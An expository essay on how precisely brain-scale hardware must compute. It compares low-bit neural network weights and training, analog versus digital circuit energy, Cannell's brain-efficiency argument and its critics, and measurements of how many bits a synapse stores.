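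Carlsmith deliberately leaves this out of his estimates. He assumes that the machine has enough memory and can read it fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, and he warns that a real computer would have to meet those conditions too. His budget therefore supports the claim that the arithmetic takes few resources, but not the stronger claim that a whole brain-scale machine would take few.

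### How few bits a finished network needs

Fewer bits per weight mean less to store and read. In 2020, Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be adequate, based only on estimates from neuroscience. AI developers have since built large artificial networks with much coarser weights. These networks differ from brains in many ways, but they can show whether a system with coarse weights can do difficult tasks.

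Nvidia's Blackwell processors can multiply numbers in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, which the company describes in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Each 4-bit number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Sixteen neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit scale factor. If the largest of sixteen weights is 0.12, the scale factor is about 0.02, so that 6 stands for 0.12. Dividing a weight of 0.057 by the scale factor gives 2.85, which rounds to 3, so the processor treats the weight as 0.06. Including its share of the scale factor, each weight takes 4.5 bits.

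Rounding a language model's weights and inputs in this way has little effect on what it can do. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same model. Both solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 76.5% at 16 bits to 75.4% at 4 bits. Across ten tests, the 4-bit version scored between 2.4 points lower and 1.9 points higher. Since some scores rose, part of the variation is probably noise.

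Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, went further and allowed each weight only three values, −1, 0 and 1, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per weight. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, on 4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It averaged 54.2 over 16 tests, compared with 55.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of five full-precision models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The other four scored between 42 and 49. Excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers, the three-valued model takes up 0.4 gigabytes, while Qwen2.5 takes up 2.6 gigabytes.

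The comparison isn't controlled. Qwen has fewer parameters but learned from 18 trillion tokens, and it scored clearly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 60.3 against 53.2. Smaller models with such weights have done much worse. On 11 tests, Ma and colleagues measured an average of 60.7 for their own model and 32.2 for OLMo-Bitnet, which has 1 billion parameters. So coarse weights can work well, but these results leave open whether a network needs more of them, or more training, to reach the same level.

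The timing of the rounding also matters. Ma and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits after training. Averaged over three tests, these versions scored 3.6 and 4.6 points below the original Qwen. The three-valued model, which had adapted to its coarse weights during training, scored only 0.7 points below the original.

Three-valued weights remove the need for a multiplier, just as spikes do, because multiplying by 1, −1 or 0 means adding the input, subtracting it or skipping it. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) uses this property to run such models quickly on ordinary processors. Addition can replace multiplication even if only one of the two factors is coarse. The spiking model of a synapse has a two-valued input and a many-valued weight, and the BitNet model has an 8-bit input and a three-valued weight.

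In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) examined 29 models with three-valued weights and found that zeros made up as much as 51.5% of the weights. Their method stores one bit for every weight to mark whether it is zero, and a second bit for the sign only if it isn't. In the model with the most zeros, this comes to 1.485 bits per weight. At that rate, 1e14 to 1e15 weights would fill 19 to 186 terabytes, less than a third of what 5-bit weights need.

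### Learning needs finer numbers

A trained network only uses its weights, but a network that is still learning also has to change them, usually in very small steps. Low-precision weights can make those steps impossible.

Suppose a weight can take whole-number values from 0 to 15 and is now 5, and that each learning step should raise it by 0.01. A machine that rounds to the nearest whole number turns 5.01 back into 5 at every step, so the weight never changes. If the machine also keeps a finer copy, which engineers call a master weight, the steps accumulate there. After about 50 steps the master weight passes 5.5, and the coarse weight becomes 6. The network uses the coarse weight for its calculations.

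Developers of low-precision models rely on higher-precision master weights during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model whose "experts", subnetworks that are only used for some tokens, have 4-bit weights when the model runs. During the last stage of training, the system keeps 32-bit master weights and rounds them to 4 bits before each calculation, so the model learns to work with the rounded values. The BitNet model, whose weights take only three values when it runs, has 16-bit master weights, which Ma and colleagues released in a separate file for training only.

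Several groups have also reduced the precision of the multiplications in training. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports a 4-bit training run and a matching 8-bit one. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company used 4-bit training for a much larger model. To check the effect, it switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points in training and trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) tests methods of 4-bit training on two smaller models. *Full-Stack FP4* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends 4-bit storage to the running averages that training keeps for each weight.

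All of them measured the loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token. The last column of the table gives the percentage by which the loss was higher with 4-bit training.

| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit training | under 1% for most of the run, slightly over 1.5% near the end |
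| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active per token) | 20 trillion | 16-bit continuations | under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit training | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active per token) | 1 trillion | 16-bit training | under 0.81% |
| Ding and colleagues | 3 billion | 64 billion | 16-bit training | 0.84% |

These increases hardly affect performance. Nvidia's 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the 8-bit version scored 62.62%. In coding, the 4-bit model scored nearly 3 points lower, which Nvidia suspects is partly noise. The result for the largest model is less direct than the others, because a short continuation in 16 bits only approximates a model that used 16 bits from the start.

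None of these runs used 4 bits for everything. Nvidia kept about 16% of the main layers of its 12-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, and training failed when the company put all of them in 4 bits. Agrusa and colleagues saw the same failure in their 8-billion-parameter model, which trained normally at first and broke down after 300 billion tokens. Ding and colleagues did use 4-bit arithmetic in every block of their network, but with a small 16-bit component beside it. Their run stopped at 64 billion tokens, too early to show whether it would have failed the same way later.

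Blackwell processors multiply 4-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, much as the synapse circuit adds 5-bit weights to a 16-bit total. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter training run also kept the master weights, the calculated changes to them and the running averages in 32 bits. "4-bit training" therefore refers to the precision of the multiplications, which take most of the computing time, and not of everything the machine stores.

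Random rounding can make the finer copy unnecessary. The machine rounds 5.01 up to 6 one time in a hundred, rather than always down to 5. After 100 steps, the weight has risen by one level on average, though a particular weight may not have moved or may have risen by two. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) explains that small changes survive on average in this way. It also treats generating so many random numbers as a bottleneck, which it addresses by sharing each one among several values.

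Errors from random rounding partly cancel when the machine averages over more data. Liu, Andronic and colleagues (2025) found in *Training with Fewer Bits* that using more examples for each update can make up for calculating the update less precisely. A brain learning from a single event can't average this way unless it spreads the change over many synapses.

Language models trained without master weights, using a method called *ECO* (2026), nearly matched models trained at higher precision. The method works best with random rounding. It adds whatever the rounding loses to the momentum, a running average of recent changes that many training methods store anyway, and the next update restores it. The fine detail must still be stored, but this no longer takes a separate copy of every weight. Ding and colleagues show that such averages can be fairly coarse too. They store one in about 5 bits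 per weight, although they keep 16-bit master weights.

The brain may not learn by anything like these methods, so the exact number of bits doesn't carry over. But any rule that adjusts a weight in small steps needs either high-precision storage or some form of randomness. Podobas's circuits for biological learning rules needed 8 to 20 bits after the binary point for this reason. A synapse that passes on signals with 5 bits of precision may therefore need two or three times as many bits in a digital model that learns.

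This makes the memory problem worse. At 16 bits per synapse, the weights fill 200 to 2,000 terabytes. Following standard practice in AI, which stores a 32-bit master weight and two 32-bit running averages, would take 1,200 to 12,000 terabytes. Learning also requires more frequent memory access. Under pairwise STDP, a synapse changes when either of its two neurons fires, and each time the machine has to read the weight and write it back. That makes four transfers for every one a fixed weight needs. At 16 bits each, these transfers total 80 to 8,000 terabytes a second, while the adders that process them would still fit on a small part of one chip.

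## The view that mixed analog and digital hardware is the efficient route

In a machine with shared adders, the arithmetic takes up little space, but the weights fill many terabytes of memory and have to travel to the adders and back. An analog grid avoids most of this traffic because the component that stores a weight also multiplies by it. However, noise builds up from one analog stage to the next. In 1998, Sarpeshkar argued that the most efficient computer would combine analog and digital. It would calculate in analog at moderate precision, spread the work over many wires, and use digital methods to clean up the signals at intervals.

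### Cleaning up an analog signal

Analog circuits need fewer parts because they use physical laws to do much of the computation. Sarpeshkar's patent *Analog computation device using separated analog signals*, filed in 1999, compares adding two 8-bit numbers on a shared wire with using a digital adder, which takes 224 transistors. A capacitor can also multiply, since the charge it collects is the current times how long it flows.

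If each analog stage adds independent jitter, the total grows with the square root of the number of stages. At 10 millivolts per stage, the signal has 17 millivolts of jitter after three stages and 40 after sixteen. Over a 1-volt range, the number of distinguishable levels falls from 100 after one stage to 25 after sixteen.

Sarpeshkar's remedy is a circuit, placed after every few stages, that returns the voltage to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. If the levels are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 volts, the circuit compares the incoming voltage with thresholds at the midpoints, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75 volts. Each threshold that the input exceeds switches on a current through a resistor, which raises the output by 0.3 volts. An input that has drifted from 0.6 to 0.64 volts exceeds two thresholds, so the output returns to 0.6. A logic gate does the same with two levels. Between these circuits the voltage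 still varies continuously, so the stages can add by joining wires, without logic gates.

Restoration works only if noise hasn't already pushed the signal past a threshold. Sarpeshkar calculates that errors stay at about one in a trillion if the noise is less than a sixteenth of the distance between levels. With 17 millivolts of jitter after three stages, the levels have to be at least 277 millivolts apart, so a 1-volt range has room for only four levels, or 2 bits. The same range has nearly 6 bits of precision if occasional confusion between neighbouring levels doesn't matter. Very reliable restoration therefore uses up most of a wire's precision, while a system that tolerates more errors can pack the levels more closely.

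### The price of one more bit

A designer who wants more precision on a single wire has to make the signal larger or the noise smaller. Heat moves electrons on and off a capacitor at random, so its voltage jitters. The mean square of this jitter is kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and C is the capacitance. For a signal with a range of V volts, the signal-to-noise ratio is V² divided by kT/C, or CV²/kT. Charging the capacitor from a V-volt supply takes an energy of CV². The energy needed for n bits is therefore

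E = kT × signal-to-noise ratio = kT × 4^n,

because n bits require 2^n levels and the power ratio is the square of that number. Each extra bit costs four times as much. The designer usually pays by quadrupling the capacitance, which also makes the circuit larger. The alternative is to do the operation four times and average the results, which halves the jitter but again takes four times the energy.

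Digital circuits grow far more slowly as bits are added. Memory and adders need a fixed number of transistors per bit, and the number of transistors in a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The table uses the same gate designs as the earlier transistor counts, and it takes the thermal minimum at room temperature.

| Precision | Analog: minimum energy (joules) | Digital memory (transistors) | Digital adder (transistors) | Digital multiplier (transistors) |
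|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.1e-18 | 24 | 112 | 380 |
| 8 bits | 2.7e-16 | 48 | 224 | 1,850 |
| 12 bits | 6.9e-14 | 72 | 336 | 4,400 |

From 4 to 12 bits, the analog minimum rises by a factor of 65,536, while the digital memory and adder triple in size and the digital multiplier grows about twelvefold. According to *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (Cressman and Sarpeshkar, 2026), going from 8 to 16 bits multiplies the resources needed for analog addition by 65,536 and those needed for digital addition by two. For digital multiplication, *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) estimates that the theoretical minimum energy falls by a factor of 16 from 32 to 8 bits, as expected if energy grows with the square of the number of bits.

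Thermal noise limits analog precision, and so does mismatch, the slight differences between transistors made to the same design. Larger transistors match better, so closer matching also takes more area and power. According to an article in ACM Queue, designers can often correct mismatch by calibration without making the components larger. Calibration can't remove thermal noise, which changes from moment to moment.

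Given these growth rates, digital circuits must be more efficient than analog ones above some level of precision. That level also depends on the resources each kind of circuit needs at low precision.

### Many wires of moderate precision

Because the energy an analog signal needs rises so steeply with its precision, splitting a precise quantity among several wires can save energy. Suppose a machine has to handle 12 bits, and each wire uses 1,000 units of energy regardless of what it carries, plus 4^n units for a signal of n bits. Twelve 1-bit wires use about 12,000 units, and a single 12-bit wire uses nearly 17 million. Three 4-bit wires use less than 3,800, the least of any equal split. If the fixed energy per wire were lower, the best design would have more wires and fewer bits on each. Sarpeshkar's claim that each wire has an optimal signal-to-noise ratio reflects this kind of trade-off.

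Cressman and Sarpeshkar describe a circuit that works this way and has to signal when it has received 4,096 (2^12) pulses. A digital counter uses twelve 1-bit units. An analog counter adds a little charge to a capacitor with each pulse and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold, but it has to distinguish 4,095 pulses from 4,096. That takes 12 bits of precision, a large capacitor and low-noise amplifiers.

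The hybrid counter has three small capacitors with 16 steps each. On every sixteenth pulse, the first capacitor empties and sends one pulse to the second, which does the same for the third. The third therefore fires after 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 pulses. Each capacitor needs only 4 bits of precision, and no circuit has to measure the voltages in between. Cressman and Sarpeshkar note that engineers have already built a silicon adder on this principle.

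A neuron resembles one of these capacitors because it sums its inputs, fires at a threshold and resets. Its spike is a restored signal, like the output of the clean-up circuit. The brain has billions of these units, and none has to be very precise. Sarpeshkar considered this hybrid, distributed design an underappreciated reason the brain can run on 12 watts.

His conclusion that the brain is a hybrid is plausible, but he bases it on efficiency rather than on observations of synapses. It assumes that evolution found the most efficient arrangement and that his analysis correctly identifies it. The counter is also more regular than a network of neurons, because its second capacitor represents exactly sixteen times as much as its first, and neurons aren't known to represent successive digits of one number. The axon keeps the spike intact, but the synapse at its end often fails to release any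 transmitter. This adds noise back to the restored signal, so any precision the brain achieves has to come largely from combining many synapses.

### Where analog arithmetic stops being cheaper

*Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) gives the most useful estimate of the crossover for neural-network arithmetic. It analyses a grid in which each cell stores a weight as digital bits and multiplies it by an input using AND gates, as a digital multiplier does. Capacitors then turn the partial products into charge, which adds up on shared wires instead of in digital adders, and a converter at the end of each column turns the sum into a digital number.

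The energy of one multiply-accumulate is then

E = E_converter / N + E_capacitors + E_gates,

where N is the number of cells that share a converter. The gates and capacitors grow with the square of the number of bits. The converter's energy has one part that grows in proportion to its bits and another that quadruples with each bit, as the thermal limit requires.

The converter has to be more precise than the numbers the grid multiplies. When a grid adds 1,152 products, as in Murmann's main example, high and low products partly cancel, so the sum varies over only a small part of its possible range. The converter needs about 5 extra bits to resolve that part, which means a grid for 4-bit numbers needs a 9-bit converter. Sharing the converter among more cells reduces the energy per cell only up to a point. Beyond that, making the grid four times as tall halves the fraction of the range over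 which the sum varies, so the converter needs another bit. The extra bit quadruples the converter's energy, and since four times as many cells share it, the energy per cell stays the same.

Murmann's formulas give the following energies in femtojoules (1e-15 joules). His own result for 4 bits is 3.8. The last column is for a digital multiply-accumulate without memory access. It is scaled from his figure of 75 femtojoules at 16 bits, assuming that energy is proportional to the square of the number of bits. All the figures are for a 28-nanometre process.

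| Precision | Converter's share | Capacitors and gates | Analog total | Digital arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.04 | 2.72 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 bits | 67 | 11 | 78 | 19 |
| 12 bits | 16,800 | 25 | 16,800 | 42 |

The analog and digital totals are equal at about 6 bits. The analog grid's total is slightly lower than the digital one at 4 bits, four times as high at 8, and 400 times as high at 12. Murmann likewise concludes that it is hard for analog circuits to compete with digital ones above 6 or 7 bits, though he warns that the results depend on his assumptions. The scaled digital figures are also rough, because the circuit that keeps the running sum shrinks more slowly than the multiplier.

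The analog grid saves more energy on memory access than on arithmetic, where an advantage of 20% at 4 bits would hardly justify a new kind of hardware. Reading one byte from even a small memory of 1 kilobyte takes about 1,000 femtojoules, and a digital accelerator reads its local memory several times per operation. Murmann puts a complete 8-bit operation in a good digital design at 150 to 200 femtojoules, around ten times the arithmetic alone. The analog grid avoids most of those reads because the weights stay in their cells and the sum builds up on a wire. It uses less energy than the complete digital operation up to somewhere between 8 and 9 bits.

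Digital designs can also keep weights next to the arithmetic. For networks with 1-bit weights and inputs, Murmann found that digital designs with a similar layout used nearly as little energy as the best analog ones. A digital circuit can also skip multiplications by zero and adapt to networks of different shapes more easily than a fixed grid. Murmann thinks that an analog advantage of 5 to 10 times is possible in practice, but only if designers take the whole system into account.

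Grids of memristors could hold far more weights in the same area, but reading them can use a lot of energy because current flows through every resistor. Murmann calculates that applying 0.5 volts to 10,000 ohms for 10 nanoseconds uses 250 femtojoules, which is more than a complete 8-bit digital operation uses. Much higher resistances would solve this problem, but they tend to vary more from one device to the next. Murmann cites a projection that such grids may one day need only 0.1 femtojoules per operation.

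The crossover, the precision above which digital becomes more efficient than analog, depends on the technology and the task. Sarpeshkar (2014), in *Analog synthetic biology*, calculated the energy and molecules needed for addition inside a yeast cell, where the number of copies of a protein represents a quantity. The analog adder needs two genes that make the same protein, because their outputs add up automatically. An 8-bit digital adder needs 129 different protein signals, each with about 20,000 copies to represent a 1. Analog addition uses less energy up to nearly 10 bits and fewer molecules up to nearly 8. If 2,000 copies were enough for a 1, the crossover in energy would fall to about 7 bits. No one has built the digital adder, and at 10 bits either version would use almost all of the cell's energy supply.

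A spiking neuron differs from Murmann's grid in two ways, one favouring digital hardware and the other analog. Because the neuron's inputs are all-or-nothing, a digital circuit only has to add, and the energy needed for addition grows in proportion to the number of bits. But a neuron that stays analog until it fires doesn't need a 9-bit converter, because it only has to detect whether its voltage has crossed a threshold, which yields a single bit. The converter accounts for most of the energy used by the analog design at 8 bits, so a chip that copied this arrangement could save much of that energy, provided that it only had to send on spikes.

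### How close the brain comes to physical limits

Early projections for analog hardware were far more optimistic than Murmann's. In *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (2013), Jennifer Hasler and Bo Marr estimated that biological neurons were 8 to 9 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than digital computation could ever become. They expected analog signal processing to close about three orders of magnitude of this gap, and circuits modelled on neurons to close up to five more. They thought analog techniques in a 10-nanometre process might match biology's efficiency, as long as most communication stayed local and signals were infrequent. Part of their case was a single transistor that stores a weight, produces a synapse-like response and learns.

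An advantage of 100 million times would require each spike arrival to count as millions of digital operations, or the digital machine to spend nearly all of its energy on something other than arithmetic. The brain's 12 watts, divided among 1e13 to 1e15 spike arrivals a second, comes to between 12 and 1,200 femtojoules per arrival. Murmann's figure of 150 to 200 femtojoules for a digital 8-bit operation falls within that range. If an arrival counts as one operation, digital arithmetic with local memory is already about as efficient as the brain.

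Jacob Cannell, who made the earlier estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 transistors per synapse, argues from physics in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain uses roughly as little energy as any machine of its kind could. He starts with the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is about 0.018 electronvolts at body or room temperature (an electronvolt is 1.6e-19 joules). A switch operating at this limit is too unreliable to use, so Cannell assumes 0.1 electronvolts for a noisy signal and 1 electronvolt for a dependable one.

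An analog signal consists of many charge carriers, such as electrons or ions, each moving partly at random. If N carriers cross on average, the number fluctuates by about √N, so the signal has roughly √N distinguishable levels. An 8-bit signal has 256 levels and needs 256², or about 65,000, carriers. Cannell's calculation accounts for each carrier's error rate and gives about 100,000. He notes that this is close to the number of ions that cross the receiving cell's membrane during a typical synaptic transmission.

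At 0.1 electronvolts each, 100,000 carriers take 1.6 femtojoules, about a fiftieth of the energy that Murmann's formula gives for 8 bits. Cannell multiplies this energy by the number of synaptic operations per second and gets 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses. At 1e13 to 1e15 spike arrivals a second, the total would be 0.016 to 1.6 watts.

Cannell treats wiring the same way. He pictures a wire as a row of devices, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next, using up to 1 electronvolt each time. Sending a reliable signal takes about 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre, which he says fits measurements of real chips well. The brain's axons and dendrites, carrying an average of 10 bits a second, would need another 0.1 to 1 watt, bringing the total for synapses and wires to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual consumption to be about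 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times as much, and concludes that the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for its size.

The wiring figures are also his reason for favouring storing weights where a machine uses them. Moving an 8-bit value 1 centimetre from a separate memory chip takes about 8,000 femtojoules by his estimate, thousands of times his minimum energy for the multiplication. At that rate, moving the 6 to 625 terabytes of weights that a machine with shared adders must read each second would take 50 to 5,000 watts. The brain sends a spike over the long distance and keeps the far more numerous weights in place. This argument relies only on the measured energy use of chip wiring, so it holds even if the brain is nowhere near a physical limit.

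### Objections to Cannell's limit

Another writer offered a reward for checking these claims, which he thought had large implications for what future AI will look like. The thread, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, contains several objections and Cannell's replies.

One participant doubted that synapses perform multiplications of any definite precision. He saw a synapse as a noisy device that behaves like a multiplier only over part of its range, and said engineers hold analog circuits to much stricter standards. Cannell answered that the comparison requires only an equivalent signal-to-noise ratio, and that the brain can learn to work around the quirks of each synapse. He also conceded that 8 bits is near the upper end of the estimates of synaptic precision.

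Cannell's minimum for the synapses depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits, because each additional bit quadruples the number of carriers needed. A 5-bit signal needs about 1,000 carriers instead of 65,000. If every synapse worked at 5 bits, the minimum would fall by a factor of 64, to between 0.002 and 0.016 watts. He expects most synapses to be less precise than 8 bits, but says the average energy would fall less than this suggests, because the few most precise synapses would account for most of it.

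In the thread, Cannell's main argument for 8 bits is about learning. Artificial networks can pass signals at 4 bits or fewer, but he thinks a stored weight needs about 8 because it has to accumulate many small, noisy changes. Experience with low-precision training supports him on storage, but it doesn't show that each transmission has to be that precise. A synapse could store a finely adjusted weight and still send a crude signal, just as an AI system keeps high-precision master weights and multiplies with 4-bit copies.

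Another participant pointed out that a spike at one synapse releases around 10,000 transmitter molecules, which the cell then has to gather up. Thousands of ions also cross the membrane and have to be pumped back. All of this uses energy. He couldn't see how such a process might be within even three orders of magnitude of the physical limit, and he called an analog multiplication that needs 100,000 times the energy of erasing a bit "physical nonsense". Cannell replied that a precise analog signal needs many carriers, and that a synapse also has to amplify the signal so that it travels further. The participant who doubted that synapses perform true multiplications still agreed that it isn't surprising for an 8-bit multiplication to need much more energy than erasing one bit.

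Counting carriers answers part of the objection. If 10,000 molecules acted independently, they could convey about 100 levels, or between 6 and 7 bits, so they wouldn't all carry the same information. But they don't act independently, because a vesicle releases its contents all at once. Suppose a synapse releases one vesicle on 30% of spikes. The average release is then 0.3 vesicles, with a random variation of 0.46 from spike to spike. The noise is larger than the signal, and adding more molecules to each vesicle wouldn't change that. An 8-bit multiplication for each spike therefore can't explain why such a synapse uses energy on thousands of molecules. The molecules may make transmission faster or the signal stronger, but Cannell's calculation doesn't show that either requires so many.

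Critics also questioned Cannell's treatment of wires. One wrote that the discussion of wiring losses seemed wrong to him but mattered little, since a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less to run than a worker on the critic's local minimum wage. Cannell's defence is that a wire is physically a chain of small parts, each of which has to pass on the signal despite noise, and that his predictions match real hardware.

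The match is weak evidence for the model, because the ordinary engineering formula gives nearly the same number. A typical wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 200 femtofarads per millimetre, so charging a millimetre of it to 1 volt takes about 200 femtojoules. The two estimates diverge at lower voltages because the ordinary formula depends on the square of the voltage. At 0.1 volts it gives 2 femtojoules, while Cannell's estimate falls only to about 10. The ordinary formula also doesn't require each nanometre of wire to overcome noise separately, because only the receiver at the end has to tell the signal from the noise. Cannell's figure therefore describes today's chips fairly well, but it doesn't establish a minimum for all electrical wires.

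The last dispute is over whether efficient synapses imply an efficient brain. Even if each synapse is close to the limit for what it does, the brain might use far more synapses than its thinking requires. Engineers can remove many connections from an artificial network with little effect on its behaviour, and one participant expected the same to be true of neurons. He also pointed out that a logic gate from the 1980s may have needed all the energy it used, yet a gate in a newer process does the same job with much less. He made the same point with the simulated gas described earlier.

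Cannell replied that the same complaint applies to any program on a graphics processor. Much of the arithmetic is wasted, for example on multiplying by zero, but engineers still rate the processor by the operations it can perform and treat the waste as a software problem. His critic answered that a processor can multiply any numbers the programmer chooses, whereas a synapse can't do arbitrary work. Cannell countered that the brain can grow, shrink and rewire its synapses, which no processor can do with its circuits.

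Cannell's distinction between hardware and software is reasonable, but it narrows his conclusion. It leaves open how much energy a machine with a different arrangement of parts would need to match what a brain achieves. If the rest of the analysis is right, the critic who raised the objection would grant only that a synapse-by-synapse simulation of a human brain in the volume of a skull may be impossible with much less than 10 watts.

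## How finely graded a synaptic weight is

The transistor and energy estimates depend heavily on how precise a synapse is, and measurements of real synapses put that precision anywhere from about 1 bit to nearly 5 bits.

Some of this disagreement arises because "precision" can refer to three quantities. The bits stored are those needed to distinguish the weights a synapse can hold over the long term. The bits conveyed are the information a single spike gives the receiving cell about the weight, and they may be far fewer because the synapse often releases no transmitter. The bits needed while learning include any finer record the synapse keeps of changes still too small to show in its weight. The best-known measurements are of the bits stored.

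### Pairs of synapses with a shared history

An ideal test of how precisely the brain sets a weight would compare two synapses that have had exactly the same experience. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* that such pairs occur naturally, because one axon occasionally makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and belong to the same stretch of the receiving cell, so a learning rule that depends on the activity of the two neurons should give them the same weight. Any difference between their weights shows how imprecisely the brain carries out the rule.

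Electron microscopy requires dead tissue, so Bartol and colleagues could not measure the weights directly. They measured the volume of the spine head, the bulb at the end of a dendritic spine. This volume correlates closely with the number of receptors, the number of vesicles ready for release, and the strength of the synapse. Recordings from mouse cortex, described in The Scientist, also confirm that larger synapses are stronger.

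The team reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. It contained 449 synapses, 287 of them on complete spines, and ten usable pairs of spines that shared both an axon and a dendrite. Seven more pairs came from two other rats. In the median pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was 8.3% of their mean, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites varied by 39% and matched no better than random pairs. A random draw of 17 pairs would match as closely as the real ones about once in 5,000 tries.

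To turn this variation into a number of levels, Bartol and colleagues imagined a ladder of sizes, each a fixed percentage larger than the one before. The spine heads covered a 60-fold range, so the number of rungs is

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z),

where z sets how much neighbouring rungs may overlap. They chose a z of about 1, which means that 69% of the synapses meant for a given rung fall within its band. Each rung is then about 17% above the last, and there are 26 of them. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, the synapse stores 4.7 bits.

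The 69% criterion is lenient, because it allows nearly a third of the synapses to fall in a neighbouring band. The team counted 23 sizes when 76% had to fall in the right band. At 95%, the same formula gives only about 14 sizes, or 3.9 bits.

Measurement errors make paired spines look less alike than they are, so their true sizes could be more precise than 4.7 bits. But size is only a proxy for strength. Bartol and colleagues note that the variability they found is about ten times lower than what other researchers found in the cortex when comparing the release probabilities of synapses joining the same two cells. Two spines of equal volume may therefore still respond differently to a spike.

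Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a method that doesn't assume overlapping bell curves. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume into separate bins, each as wide as the typical variation within a pair. This took 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. They then calculated the Shannon entropy, the average amount of information gained by learning which bin a spine belongs to:

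H = Σ_i p_i log₂(1/p_i),

where p_i is the fraction of spines in bin i. If every bin were equally full, the entropy would be log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. The fullest bin held 36 spines, three times an equal share, and this unevenness lowered the entropy to 4.1 bits.

The new count of 24 rests on mostly the same data as the earlier 26, so it does not independently confirm it. Two changes in the calculation also offset each other. Samavat and colleagues put the typical variation at 12% instead of 8.3%, which would reduce the earlier count to 19. They also included the full 163-fold range of spine sizes, which brings the count back up to 23. Much of the increase in variation may come from the formula for the standard deviation. With only two values, dividing by N − 1 instead of N raises the result by a factor of √2, which would turn 8.3% into 11.7%.

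### Why another method finds fewer levels

In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban (2023) collected published spine sizes from eight kinds of mammal, including mice, dolphins and humans. They calculated that the volume or surface area of a spine holds 1.9 to 3.4 bits, enough for 4 to 10 levels. At the usual density of synapses, a cubic centimetre of cortex would store roughly 125 to 190 gigabytes. For spine volumes in the rat hippocampus, they found 2.7 to 2.8 bits, well below the figures from paired synapses.

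They also used Shannon entropy, so the disagreement comes from how far apart two sizes have to be to count as different. Karbowski and Urban had no pairs to compare. They assumed that the smallest meaningful difference depends on random fluctuations in actin, the protein that forms a spine's skeleton. For volumes in cubic micrometres, their formula is

Δ = 0.226 × V^(5/6),

where V is the average volume of the spines in the population.

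For the rat spines that Samavat and colleagues measured, this formula gives a step of 0.0125 cubic micrometres, which is 40% of their average volume of 0.031. The standard deviation of the volumes was about equal to the average, as in an exponential distribution, for which the entropy is log₂(eV/Δ), where V is the average volume and Δ is the step. This comes to about 2.75 bits, compared with 4.1 bits by the other method, so the estimate depends substantially on the assumption.

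The difference is largest for small spines. Karbowski and Urban use the same step for every spine in a population, but in the paired synapses the step seems to grow with the spine. The median spine in the rat data has a volume of 0.018 cubic micrometres, so a 17% step would be 0.003 cubic micrometres, a quarter of the step based on actin. Since most spines are small, the actin-based step merges many sizes that the paired method separates.

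For the rat hippocampus, the paired method is more convincing because it measures the variation instead of assuming it. Karbowski and Urban calculate that a 50% error in their assumed noise could change the entropy by up to 40%. But their survey covers far more of the brain, and we can't infer from 17 pairs in one region that synapses elsewhere are equally precise.

A more basic limitation of both entropy calculations is that they count all variation among synapses, including any that learning didn't cause. Karbowski and Urban found 4 to 5 bits in spine length, more than in spine volume. But when Bartol and colleagues compared paired spines, the neck lengths matched poorly, which suggests that a synapse's history doesn't determine them.

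### Two states in the mouse cortex

Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, separated the variation that paired synapses share from the rest. They used electron microscope images of a block of mouse visual cortex measuring 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres. Software traced the cells and found 3.2 million synapses, and people spent about 1,300 hours correcting the tracing. The team then selected 1,960 of these synapses, which connected 334 neurons of a single type, the pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3.

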